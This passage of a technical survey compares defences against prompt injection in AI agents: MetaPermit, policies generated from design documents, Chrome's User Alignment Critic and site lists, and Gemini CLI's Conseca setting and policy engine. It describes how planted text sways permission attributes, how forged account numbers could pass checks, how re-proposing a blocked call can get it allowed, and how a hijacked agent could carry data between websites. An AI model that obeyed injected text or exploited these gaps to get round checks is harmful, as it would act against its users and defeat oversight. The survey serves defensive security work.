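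They also tested the attribute step on its own by giving the model 95 malicious calls directly, along with planted text that revealed the rules and told it which values to choose. MetaPermit blocked all 95, although the text changed `intent_risk` to a permissive value for 16 of them. The two attributes that outside text supposedly can't influence also changed, one in two calls and the other in one, though random variation could explain so few changes. The result is encouraging, but nobody refined the planted text through repeated attempts.

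False facts are a more serious worry. The prompt tells the model to treat a value found only in outside text as misaligned unless the user's request needs it. If Alice asks the agent to pay the account in a notice, her request needs the account number, so a forged one would probably pass. These tests don't cover the problem because the five attack texts work by giving the agent instructions.

Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit with a model that only answers yes or no to each call. On a sample of tasks with Qwen3-235B, the agent completed 29% with MetaPermit and 13% with the yes-or-no model, and almost no attacks succeeded against either. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attributes, because the printed prompts differ in more than the output format, which Ma and colleagues describe as the only difference. MetaPermit's prompt warns that tool results may contain injections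 and lists requests to ignore, such as sending money or changing passwords. The other prompt has no such warning.

Another test ran MetaPermit 20 times on each of 50 proposed calls, with identical inputs each time. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 21 calls, compared with 16 for the yes-or-no model. It sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked each of the other 29, so a hijacked agent might get a blocked call allowed by proposing it again. A Conseca policy doesn't vary during a task, because the model writes it once.

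A MetaPermit result is also relevant to Conseca and Progent. In 70 cases where MetaPermit blocked a call, the agent completed 42 tasks when it received the reason and 35 when it received no message. Withholding the reasons to deny clues to a hijacked agent therefore also means that fewer tasks are completed.

### Policies from design documents

A model can also write the policy before any user makes a request. In Kholkar and Ahuja's system, one model reads an application's design documents and the prompts in its source code, picks out the sentences that set security rules, and sorts them by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. A second model checks the first one's work, and the system adds examples from the documents. A security engineer can then approve the result, reject it or ask for changes.

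For a human resources agent, one such rule limits access to resolved cases in the company's case portal. Outsiders would find it hard to influence this rule because they would have to change the company's own documents. But the rules cover the whole application, so they have the same limits as any fixed policy.

The isolation also ends when the application starts running. The system puts the finished rules in the prompt of another model, which reads each input and output and decides whether it complies, so an attacker can aim text at that model. Across the two applications, GPT-4o got 68% to 73% of test cases right, and Gemma-1B, a much smaller model, got 32% to 42%. Kholkar and Ahuja present this check as a first line of defence, with people reviewing ambiguous cases. A developer could instead use code to enforce rules that restrict tool calls, as the Cedar systems do.

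### Chrome

Google has built isolated checks into Chrome, where an agent can browse websites and act on them for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads web pages and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action based on whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, so a malicious page can't prompt it directly. Parker cites the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

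A related check controls which websites the agent may use. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that visits both could carry data between them. Chrome therefore keeps a list of permitted sites for each session. When the planner tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the task needs it. The full design has two lists, one for sites the agent may read and one for sites where it may also click and type. The browser can prevent the agent from seeing content from any site that isn't on the first list.

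So a model decides what goes on the lists, and the browser can enforce them with code. Other checks don't need a model's judgement. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to hide stolen text in an address.

The critic, like DRIFT's judge, may have too little information to decide well, since a harmful action may look ordinary when reduced to metadata. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic is right. He reports that the first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could act, so the separate limit on reading came later, if at all.

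Google Cloud has since written about employees using Chrome's "auto browse" automation, so the browser's agent is in use. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that, if an injection succeeds, the preconditions for stealing data across websites exist in Chrome with Gemini. The researchers demonstrated the full attack only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser.

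### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI's optional Conseca setting is the closest thing Google documents to a deployed policy generator. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes it as using a language model to "dynamically generate and enforce security policies". If that is literally true, a model also enforces the policies, which would give up the main guarantee of Tsai and Bagdasarian's design. The wording may be loose, but a developer should check before relying on the setting.

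Gemini CLI also has a policy engine in which code applies hand-written rules. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule can allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's approval. By default, read-only tools generally run without approval, while tools that write files or run shell commands need it. Google's description doesn't explain how these rules combine with a Conseca policy.

Even in this simpler system, rules stored in a project's own folder currently have no effect, and an underscore in a tool server's name can cause that server's rules to fail without warning.

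### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the isolated model reads | What it produces | When | What must be trusted | What follows if it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | The request | Tool calls that use labels for outside text | Throughout the task | The request and the code that handles the labels | The wrong tool calls run |
| AirGapAgent | The task and the user's data | The data the agent may see | Before the agent talks to an outsider | The task description and the stored data | Private data is exposed, or the agent lacks a detail it needs |
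| CaMeL | The request and tool documentation | A program for the whole task | Before any outside text arrives | The interpreter and the hand-written policies | The task fails or takes wrong steps, within the policies |
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Rules for tool calls | Before the agent starts | The generator, its inputs and the enforcer | Excess or missing permissions for the whole task |
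| Progent, first policy | The request and the tool list | Rules for tool calls | Before the agent starts | The generator, its inputs and the enforcer | Excess or missing permissions until an update corrects them |
| ROPE | The request, account facts and the list of sensitive arguments | Permitted sources for each argument | Before the agent starts | The model, the checks on senders and the user's records | The agent may use a bad source, or can't use a good one |
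| MetaPermit, as tested | No isolated model, since the one that fills in the attributes also reads tool results | Five attribute values | Before each tool call | That model and the fixed rules | One bad call runs, or one good call fails |
| Policies from design documents | Design documents and source-code prompts | Rules for an application | Before deployment | The documents, the reviewers and the model that applies the rules | Every task inherits the mistake |
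| Chrome | The user's goal and metadata about the action | A verdict on an action or a new site | Before each action or new site | The critic and the browser's code | One bad action runs, or a bad site joins the session's list |
| Gemini CLI with Conseca | The user's prompt, and possibly other inputs | A policy for tool use | After the user's prompt | The generator and the enforcer, which may be a model | Excess or missing permissions |
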